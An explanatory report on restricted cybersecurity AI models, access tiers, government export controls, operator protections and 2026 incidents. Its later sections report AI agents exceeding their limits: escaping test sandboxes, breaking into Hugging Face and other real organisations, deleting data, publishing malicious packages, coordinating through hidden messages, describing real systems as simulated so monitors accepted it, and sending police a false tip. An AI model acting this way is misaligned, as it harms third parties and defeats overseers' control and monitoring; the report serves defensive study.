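Anthropic also distinguishes between using a model directly and receiving its results. It considers direct access riskiest because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. Customers of its code-scanning product, Claude Security, receive a list of flaws but cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. That list would still help an attacker, so it also matters that customers may scan only code they own.

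Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers through which the company has granted permissions since 6 October. Customers need no approval for everyday work such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws.

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
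| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three tiers include the Mythos models, so even the lowest tier gives access to a model Anthropic once reserved for Glasswing. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference.

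Security requirements are stricter at higher tiers. For Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. It must also replace its API keys, the codes that let its programs use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will need a login method that resists phishing and can no longer use long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. For both tiers, the organisation itself attests that it has these controls.

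Applicants for Red Team Access must also prove that they do red-team work. A penetration-testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent CVE record crediting it with finding a flaw. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Glasswing's members move into Specialized Access without reapplying for current models, according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

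Anthropic may turn down an organisation whose main business isn't defensive, whose work Anthropic cannot confirm, or that could be forced to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic can remove firms that skip this step. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. If an organisation that uses Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose their special permissions until it is back within the limit.

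### Restrictions in December 2026

By December, OpenAI had also moved towards restricting permissions, although it still kept some specialised models back. Daybreak Blue, its tier for common defensive work, reduces refusals on two general models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Blue users can also run Astra, but with its standard safeguards. Companies need the higher tier, Daybreak Red, for fewer refusals on Astra. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from network addresses on an approved list.

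| Company | What only approved users get | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2; fewer safeguards on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Members of the Cyber Verification Program |
| OpenAI | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Daybreak Blue members |
| OpenAI | Fewer refusals on Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra; GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red members |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red members with separate approval |
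| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners |
| Microsoft | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Customers who pass Microsoft's vetting |

The entries for Google and Microsoft are based on their July announcements. Both companies also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, but their customers still need Anthropic's approval for the reduced safeguards. Customers using Google's Agent Platform must also agree to share data with Anthropic.

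### A small circle or wide access

OpenAI argued for wide access in its action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, published on 30 April 2026. It opposed limiting powerful models to "a very small number of approved partners", because criminals will use whatever tools they can get and existing models already help them. National security depends on many defenders, including local governments and small utilities, so a programme that equips only a few large companies leaves most targets exposed. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

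OpenAI also offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group first, although at the time its programme looked very different from Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's tiers with the roughly 40 organisations that were getting Mythos Preview. OpenAI's first group consisted of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. In the action plan, OpenAI also promised priority to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of other users, starting with finance. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members for a similar reason.

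Anthropic never argued that a small group would be enough. In June it expected that hundreds of thousands of defenders would need the most advanced tools. If so, Glasswing's 200 members were at most one in a thousand of them. Anthropic was waiting for safeguards that were precise as well as strong. The companies therefore disagreed mainly about how soon to widen access and how much to rely on identity checks in the meantime.

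Identity checks make users accountable, and they deter people who don't want to give their names. They cannot reveal what a person with a genuine passport and a clean record intends to do, and OpenAI itself does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. The risk also grows with the number of users. Suppose each approved account has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of ending up in an attacker's hands. With 200 accounts, the chance of at least one such case in a year is

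1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

With 10,000 accounts, some misuse is almost certain, so a company that offers wide access has to limit what each account can do and watch for abuse. Restricting access to a few organizations helps less than it might seem, because a large bank may give access to dozens of employees.

The strength of each argument depends on the task. Public models can already find many flaws, so keeping ordinary defenders from using a better model for this leaves many flaws unfixed and does little to hinder attackers. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in writing exploits, which is also where approving the wrong user does the most damage. It makes sense to let many verified users find and confirm flaws with these models, and to let far fewer build exploits or attack live systems. Both companies now do roughly this, although Anthropic includes its strongest models even in the lowest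 tier and relies on safeguards to limit what people do with them.

### Three applicants

A large bank was a natural choice for Glasswing because it can repair the software it writes. A bank that applies now should start with Defense Access and Daybreak Blue for its security staff and the programmers who handle flaws. If it has an in-house red team, employees who play the attacker, that team can apply for Red Team Access. The team would have to name its leader, give its size and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test. The bank would also need its listing in the register for its sector and proof of its security programme, such as the cybersecurity section of its annual report.

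Most banks don't need Specialized Access. Anthropic requires applicants to show which authorised work they cannot do with Red Team Access, and running critical infrastructure is not enough on its own. A team that tests the systems banks use to send money to each other might qualify.

A company that makes controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves in water plants, can fix a flaw once for all its customers. Under Glasswing's criterion, its case for early access depends on how many people those plants serve. If 500 plants used its controllers and each served 250,000 people, an attack could affect 125 million people. A company that supplied 40 plants, each serving 50,000 people, would reach only 2 million and would probably lose its place to a larger company, even if the smaller company's code were worse.

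The smaller maker can still apply for Defense Access to examine and confirm flaws in its own code. If it wants to write exploits, it needs Red Team Access. It should test them on equipment disconnected from any real plant, since Anthropic prohibits physical damage in every tier. Many makers of industrial equipment have no red team. They can hire a testing firm, but the firm has to apply for access itself, and it needs separate approval to use the model for clients. A company choosing between applicants should give a maker like this high priority if the maker has staff to write the fixes and a way to get them to the plants.

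A lone researcher had little chance of joining Glasswing, because no large population depended on the researcher's code. Defense Access is open to individuals with a paid plan and a government ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. It covers independent work on bug bounties, so a researcher can confirm a flaw in someone else's software within the bounty's rules. Researchers on Anthropic's cheapest paid plan have to buy extra credits to use Mythos. Daybreak Blue is also open to individuals who pay for a plan and a hardware key.

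Individuals cannot get Red Team Access, however good their record. A researcher who runs a registered testing firm could apply through it and offer a recent CVE credit in the firm's name as evidence. Without that credit or an accreditation, the firm would have to be at least a year old and employ two certified testers, so a researcher who works alone could not qualify that way.

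## Government control over access, and operators outside the United States

An organisation that has passed an AI company's checks can still lose access to the model if a government intervenes. This happened on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing members. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer.

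### The directive of 12 June

Lutnick used an export control, which requires a company to get a government licence before sending a sensitive product abroad. US rules also treat giving such technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign engineers in American offices, including Anthropic's own. Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

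Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called the administration about Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

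Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for Americans too. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic complied but objected that the bypass was minor. Amazon had essentially asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic argued that companies could hardly release any new models if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security,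 read a copy of Amazon's findings and also concluded that the prompts supported defensive work.

These tests address the concern about Fable 5's safeguards much better than the concern about foreign intelligence. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so its safety depended mainly on who could use it. Evidence that public models can find the same few flaws does not settle whether a particular partner might pass Mythos to a foreign military.

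The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Other specialists pointed out that customers normally use an AI model remotely, without receiving a copy, and that the export rules do not cover remote access.

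### What defenders lost and how access returned

The order came ten days after Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, said the shutdown cut short a period in which companies were searching for flaws and trying new ways of working. She also warned that a ban by nationality could split security teams, slow their patching and push staff towards less transparent workarounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

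On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies on an approved list, including their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

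By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. It worked in over 99% of cases but stopped harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Mythos 5 did not return for everyone on 30 June, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on wider access. Two weeks later, Anthropic said only that it had begun the rollout outside the United States. An organisation on the approved list lost at least 14 days of access, or about 8% of a six-month head start. A foreign member that got the model back on 14 July lost 32 days, or about 18%. The delay mattered less for teams that could continue with another model or already had more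 confirmed flaws than they could fix.

### Preparing for a supplier to disappear

A security team that depends on one AI supplier can lose an important tool within hours, even if the supplier is in the same country and neither has done anything wrong. The team should first find out where it uses the supplier's model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to trace every internal tool and outside service that might call the model, including any that switch to the newest version automatically. They should also check which users are foreign nationals and whether their contracts and data rules allow a substitute. These checks require staff time but no new technology.

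Keeping findings in-house probably brings the most benefit for the money and effort involved. If a team records each candidate finding on its own systems, along with the code version and the steps to reproduce the problem, people or another model can continue the work. This mainly requires record-keeping and secure storage. A harness that works with several models also makes switching easier, but engineers have to build it, maintain it and retest it whenever a model changes.

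Using a second supplier costs more, and the operator has to apply again, sign another contract, meet another set of security requirements and test how well the second model works on its code. At the prices used earlier, a search might cost $1,200. Running every search on two similarly priced models would double that. Repeating only one search in ten would add an average of $120 per search and still keep the second system working. Reviewers would have more candidate findings to check, but some would be flaws that the first model had missed.

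Having two American suppliers doesn't guarantee access, because the US government can restrict both at once. On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the US government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). An operator with OpenAI as its backup would have kept the older models but might have had to wait for GPT-5.6.

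Open-weight models protect best against losing access because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever its maker or a government decides later. The operator needs expensive hardware and people who can run the model, or it must rent computers and depend on a cloud company. It may also get weaker results. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, but those flaws were simple, so the match is weak evidence of how it would do in harder searches. A small water company would do well to start with good records and a public model as a backup. For a large bank outside the United States, a tested open-weight system is probably worth the cost.

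### Who got access outside the United States

British banks were already waiting for Mythos before the June order. On 29 May Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis but the matter had become "somewhat caught up" with the US administration, Reuters reported. After the order, the British government lobbied for an exemption, according to Ingham's *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (2026). White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of one, according to Koopman's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026).

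In *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, Harriet Rees told Reuters' Phoebe Seers that very few banks in Britain had Mythos by mid-July, and that most of them were the local operations of US lenders. Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government-appointed adviser on AI in finance, wanted Britain to build its own models and, in the meantime, form relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China.

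OpenAI was quicker to offer its models abroad. According to Quinn, Lloyds, Nationwide and HSBC received GPT-5.5-Cyber, while Santander and NatWest had access to it through existing agreements. OpenAI also offered it to financial organisations in Japan, Canada and the European Union. Some British banks therefore had a specialised model while they waited for Mythos.

Banks in the euro area still had no access to Mythos in early July, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to its new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received Mythos 5. ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra by then, according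 to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. Techzine reported that ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the newest version.

ENISA's access lets European officials test the model, but it does not let a bank search its own code. The reports on banks predate October, when Anthropic opened its three tiers to applicants, so more foreign banks may have access to Mythos now.

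### What supervisors expect of banks

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), warned banks and insurers about Mythos by name on 29 April. In an email to their technology, security and risk chiefs, OSFI wrote that such models "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". It recommended practices for finding, reducing and responding to risks faster. Reuters obtained the email through an access-to-information request, but officials had blacked out parts of it, including some of the advice, according to *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026).

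In May, the UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement. They told firms to prepare to assess and fix many more flaws, more quickly and with automation where appropriate. They also said firms should keep track of outside software, consider their insurance and make sure their boards understand the risks. The authorities said they were bringing together existing messages and did not intend to create new expectations.

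The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, was firmer. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of its supervisory board, said in May that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" (quoted in Free Malaysia Today, *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*, 2026). On 7 July the board's chair, Claudia Buch, wrote to the banks' chief executives, giving each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan with resources, responsibilities and deadlines (Buch, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026).

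Buch told banks to protect systems connected to the internet first, speed up patching, improve monitoring and check whether their technology suppliers could keep up. Over the longer term, they should replace unsupported systems and rehearse attacks that use zero-days. Banks remain fully accountable for services they outsource. Buch suggested AI tools for finding flaws only where appropriate, after a risk assessment and with human oversight, and did not require a restricted model. A bank without Mythos could therefore meet these expectations.

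The ECB also gave banks until February 2027, instead of September 2026, to complete an annual questionnaire on technology risk, and said it would consider changes to inspections case by case. AFME, which lobbies for banks in Europe, had asked it to cancel the questionnaire and delay inspections and simulated attacks, because all of these occupied the specialists needed for repairs.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) set out possible steps for the wider EU financial sector under existing rules. None of this gives banks outside the United States the same chance to find flaws in their own code early. It still makes sense to demand that banks replace old systems and install patches faster, because they can do both without a restricted model.

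### Arguments over the state's role

Lutnick justified state control on national security grounds. A government may know about a customer's ties to foreign intelligence that an AI company cannot discover, and a mistake could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Anthropic accepts part of this argument and believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

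Another argument for state involvement is that access should be fair. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, made this case in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026). It called for measures to give the EU and its member states adequate access to new models, and warned that limiting access to certain kinds of institution or certain countries would fragment the EU's financial market. It also argued that the least prepared institution can endanger the rest because banks are so closely connected. But a national government is likely to serve its own institutions first, as happened with the list of 26 June. Fair access across borders would need an agreement between governments, and Bailey called for international coordination in July.

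Public authorities can also hold AI companies to account. Rohit Dhawan, the head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group and another government-appointed adviser, suggested that Britain designate AI companies as "critical" suppliers to finance, so that financial regulators would oversee them. Without such powers, governments outside the United States depend heavily on the companies' cooperation. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

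Critics of the June order objected first to the delay. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. They wrote that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Stamos also feared that American companies would stop building models that can do defensive research. Moussouris argued that any fix for Amazon's bypass would make the model less useful to defenders. The new classifier blocked more harmless requests, which partly supported this argument, although Anthropic expected to refine it.

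Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, worried about favouritism and expected companies to spend their time "competing for political favors" instead of improving their products. A list that one minister can change at any time makes this more likely, because a company that loses its place may have no published rule to appeal to.

Others suspected that the order was political. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. During the June dispute, Anthropic brought in a security researcher, whom the administration called a "radical Democrat". These events gave Anthropic's customers reason to doubt that the order rested only on technical evidence. This does not prove that politics caused the order, however, and officials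 also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

Some of these problems come from the lack of agreed rules on when a government should act. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners have begun drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass, based on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale could make decisions about safeguards more predictable, but governments would still need separate rules for judging which customers are a security risk.

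## Protecting the model, the findings and the systems being tested

People Anthropic had not approved began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company launched Project Glasswing, according to press reports. After a company grants access, approved users can also misuse the model, thieves can steal the list of flaws it finds, and an AI agent can attack systems other than its target.

### Outsiders who get hold of the model

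The unapproved users were a small group who talked on a private Discord channel, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's web address from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group was still using the model about two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks.

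The group showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, and said it had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). The evidence that outsiders used the model is therefore fairly strong, but the claim that they did no harm relies mainly on their own account.

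The group used the model on computers that Anthropic or its supplier controlled, so Anthropic could end the group's access. But a thief who copied the model's weights could keep using them indefinitely. From early April, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

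An operator normally has no copy of the weights, so it mainly has to protect its accounts and keys. Stolen access can look like ordinary use until somebody compares it with what the team was doing. Warning signs include logins from unfamiliar devices, activity when nobody was at work and a bill that is too large for the work done. Hardware keys, short-lived API keys and a list of approved network addresses all make stolen login details less useful. Contractors should get only the access they need for a job and lose it when the job ends. The operator should verify users' identities even at a web address that few people know.

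### Approved users who misuse it

An employee with legitimate access to the model might look for flaws in a competitor's product, sell an exploit or use the employer's account for private bug-bounty work. Criminals also pay insiders, and a security tester with a restricted model would have more to sell than most employees. In 2025 hackers tried to bribe staff at the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance, Kraken and Coinbase. Coinbase lost customer data, while the other two blocked the attempts with AI and strict access rules, according to DL News' *Binance and Kraken dodged Coinbase-style breaches using AI, employee access rules*.

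The AI company can see a request to test a server but often cannot tell whether the server belongs to the user's employer. The employer knows which servers it owns but may never look at the request. It should therefore keep a list of the code and systems that staff may examine, record which job each session belongs to and check the records against the list. It should ask for an explanation when a request involves a system that isn't on the list or when an employee downloads hundreds of findings at once.

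An operator can also require a second person's approval before anyone writes an exploit. This is hard in a team of two or three, where an occasional review by someone outside the team may be the best option. The reviewer needs records that the testers cannot edit. Those records may describe unfixed flaws, so they need as much protection as the findings.

### The list of unfixed flaws

A thief who steals a list of confirmed flaws doesn't have to find or check them. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, which leaves nearly 4,500 without a known fix. Some will be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. The maintainers and six outside security firms also hold parts of this information, so a thief could target them as well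 as Anthropic.

An operator's list is shorter but can do more damage to the operator, especially if it includes working exploits and a map of the network. The operator should encrypt the list, store exploits separately and show each reviewer only the findings that person is working on. It should delete an exploit once staff have installed the fix and used the exploit to confirm the fix works.

The theft of a list of findings may go unnoticed until the attacks begin. Defenders could detect it sooner by adding a convincing but false finding about a decoy machine that no employee has any reason to use. If someone then tries to exploit the invented flaw, the list has probably leaked.

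Anthropic publishes hashes of its findings so that it can later prove what it had found. It uses SHA-3-512, a function that turns a text of any length into a string of 512 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the hash or to find two texts with the same hash.

If m is the written description of a flaw and H is the hash function, Anthropic publishes

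c = H(m)

and keeps m private. When it publishes m after the disclosure period, anyone can calculate H(m) and compare the result with c. If they match, Anthropic had the same description when it published the hash.

An attacker may be able to guess a short or predictable description. Suppose it named only one of 100 types of flaw and one of a million lines of code. An attacker could hash all 100 million combinations on an ordinary computer within minutes and see which one matched. The finder can prevent this by adding a secret random string r to the description m and publishing H(r, m). If r is 128 bits long, the attacker also has to guess among 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible strings.

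Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, an entry contains only the hash and a date. After notification, Anthropic adds the severity and the date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, so Anthropic cannot quietly remove its mistakes. But the commitment dates come from the company's own records and may be earlier than the day it calculated the hash, so a sceptic can rely instead on the day the hash first appeared in public.

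An operator could use the same method to prove to a supplier or an insurer the date it found a flaw. The hash would also prove that the operator knew about a flaw it had not fixed, so its lawyers should approve this first. The original description still has to be stored safely, because hashing doesn't protect it.

### Agents that break into other organisations

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Testers usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop its actions affecting anything outside. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in hacking tests had reached real organisations.

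OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test described earlier, on models with reduced safeguards. The agents were looking for answers to the test, and they used previously unknown flaws in a service connected to the sandbox to reach the internet. Some then searched the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents that were supposed to work separately also left each other messages and shared what they had found.

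They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained login details for the company's messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected, but it later found more affected outside services than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

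Tasks the agents could not solve played a large part in the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

OpenAI also missed early warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent's messages and unauthorised internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

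OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into a total of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left internet access open, even though Claude was told in its prompts that it had none. Claude therefore did not have to break out of anything, although *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) described the incidents as breakouts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in records that its first review had missed.

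| Claude model | What it did | Known harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took login details, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | Fifteen real systems ran it; Mythos 5 then entered a security company's database | Kept describing the environment as simulated |
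| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Entered accounts unrelated to the test | Stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to end its task | No worse than the other three, by Anthropic's preliminary assessment | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

Anthropic tried to contact the organisations affected by the first three incidents and reached two. Neither had noticed the break-in, so an operator cannot count on the victim to report one.

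### How far the models themselves were at fault

In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but it revised this view in September. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

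In a simulated version of a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate the danger in real use. That rate is still far too high for an operator to rely on the model's judgement alone.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem, even though it had deliberately turned on internet access. In 9 of its 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate in Anthropic's first review was 6 in 141,006 (about one in 23,500). A low average across many tests can therefore hide a much higher risk in a single difficult task with internet access.

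On 9 October Anthropic disclosed several later cases unrelated to hacking tests in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), some involving US government websites. Mythos Preview could not reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw to run commands on a university's server. Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

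Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover it had been sent for 72 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic considered the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, but switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

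### The European Commission's response

In October the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins, after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

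The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research, and legal experts question whether it covers break-ins during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. An investigation of the AI companies would not settle who is responsible if a bank's agent breaks into a supplier's network, so the bank should address this in its contracts.

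### Before an agent goes near live systems

Anthropic found that the safeguards on the public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Users of a restricted model work without some of those safeguards, so they need other protection. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists what Anthropic now asks of organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and most of that list also suits an operator.

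The agent should work on a copy of the system, in a sandbox with no internet access except a connection to the model. Before every run, staff should confirm that the sandbox is closed rather than assume that a supplier has closed it. An infrastructure operator should also cut any route from the sandbox to its live network. If an agent reaches live systems, a bank can lose data, and a water company could lose control of its pumps.

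The agent's prompt should name the permitted targets and actions, and it should give instructions instead of describing the environment. If somebody has left a connection open, "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the agent to treat real systems as simulated, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. Testers should also check that the task is possible. They can't do this when the task is to find unknown flaws, because there may be none, so they should set a time limit and tell the agent that finding nothing is an acceptable result.

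A monitor should watch the agent while it works and be able to stop it. Suppose the sandbox fails in one run out of 100 and the monitor misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, an agent gets out unnoticed in

1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

of runs. The real risk is higher if the monitor trusts the agent's own explanation. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted its claim that everything was simulated. A monitor that checks network traffic against a list of permitted addresses does not depend on that explanation.

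Somebody also has to respond to the alerts. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which is longer than a normal working day. An operator that does not have staff to respond to alerts overnight should not leave an agent running overnight.

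Even rare misbehaviour adds up over a long search. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, puts attempts to get around restrictions at less than 0.01% of the model's responses. A search with 100,000 responses could include up to ten such attempts.

### When attackers take over a defender's AI tool

In October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance after months of preparation. They used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company's AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the wallet systems that control its cryptocurrency. Binance later rebuilt systems and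 withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

Security executive Ori Segal saw only one new element in the Binance hack, the use of the company's own AI tool, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. An AI tool that works on behalf of employees needs access to some of the systems they use. An attacker who takes control of the tool can use that access too, and the activity may look like normal work.

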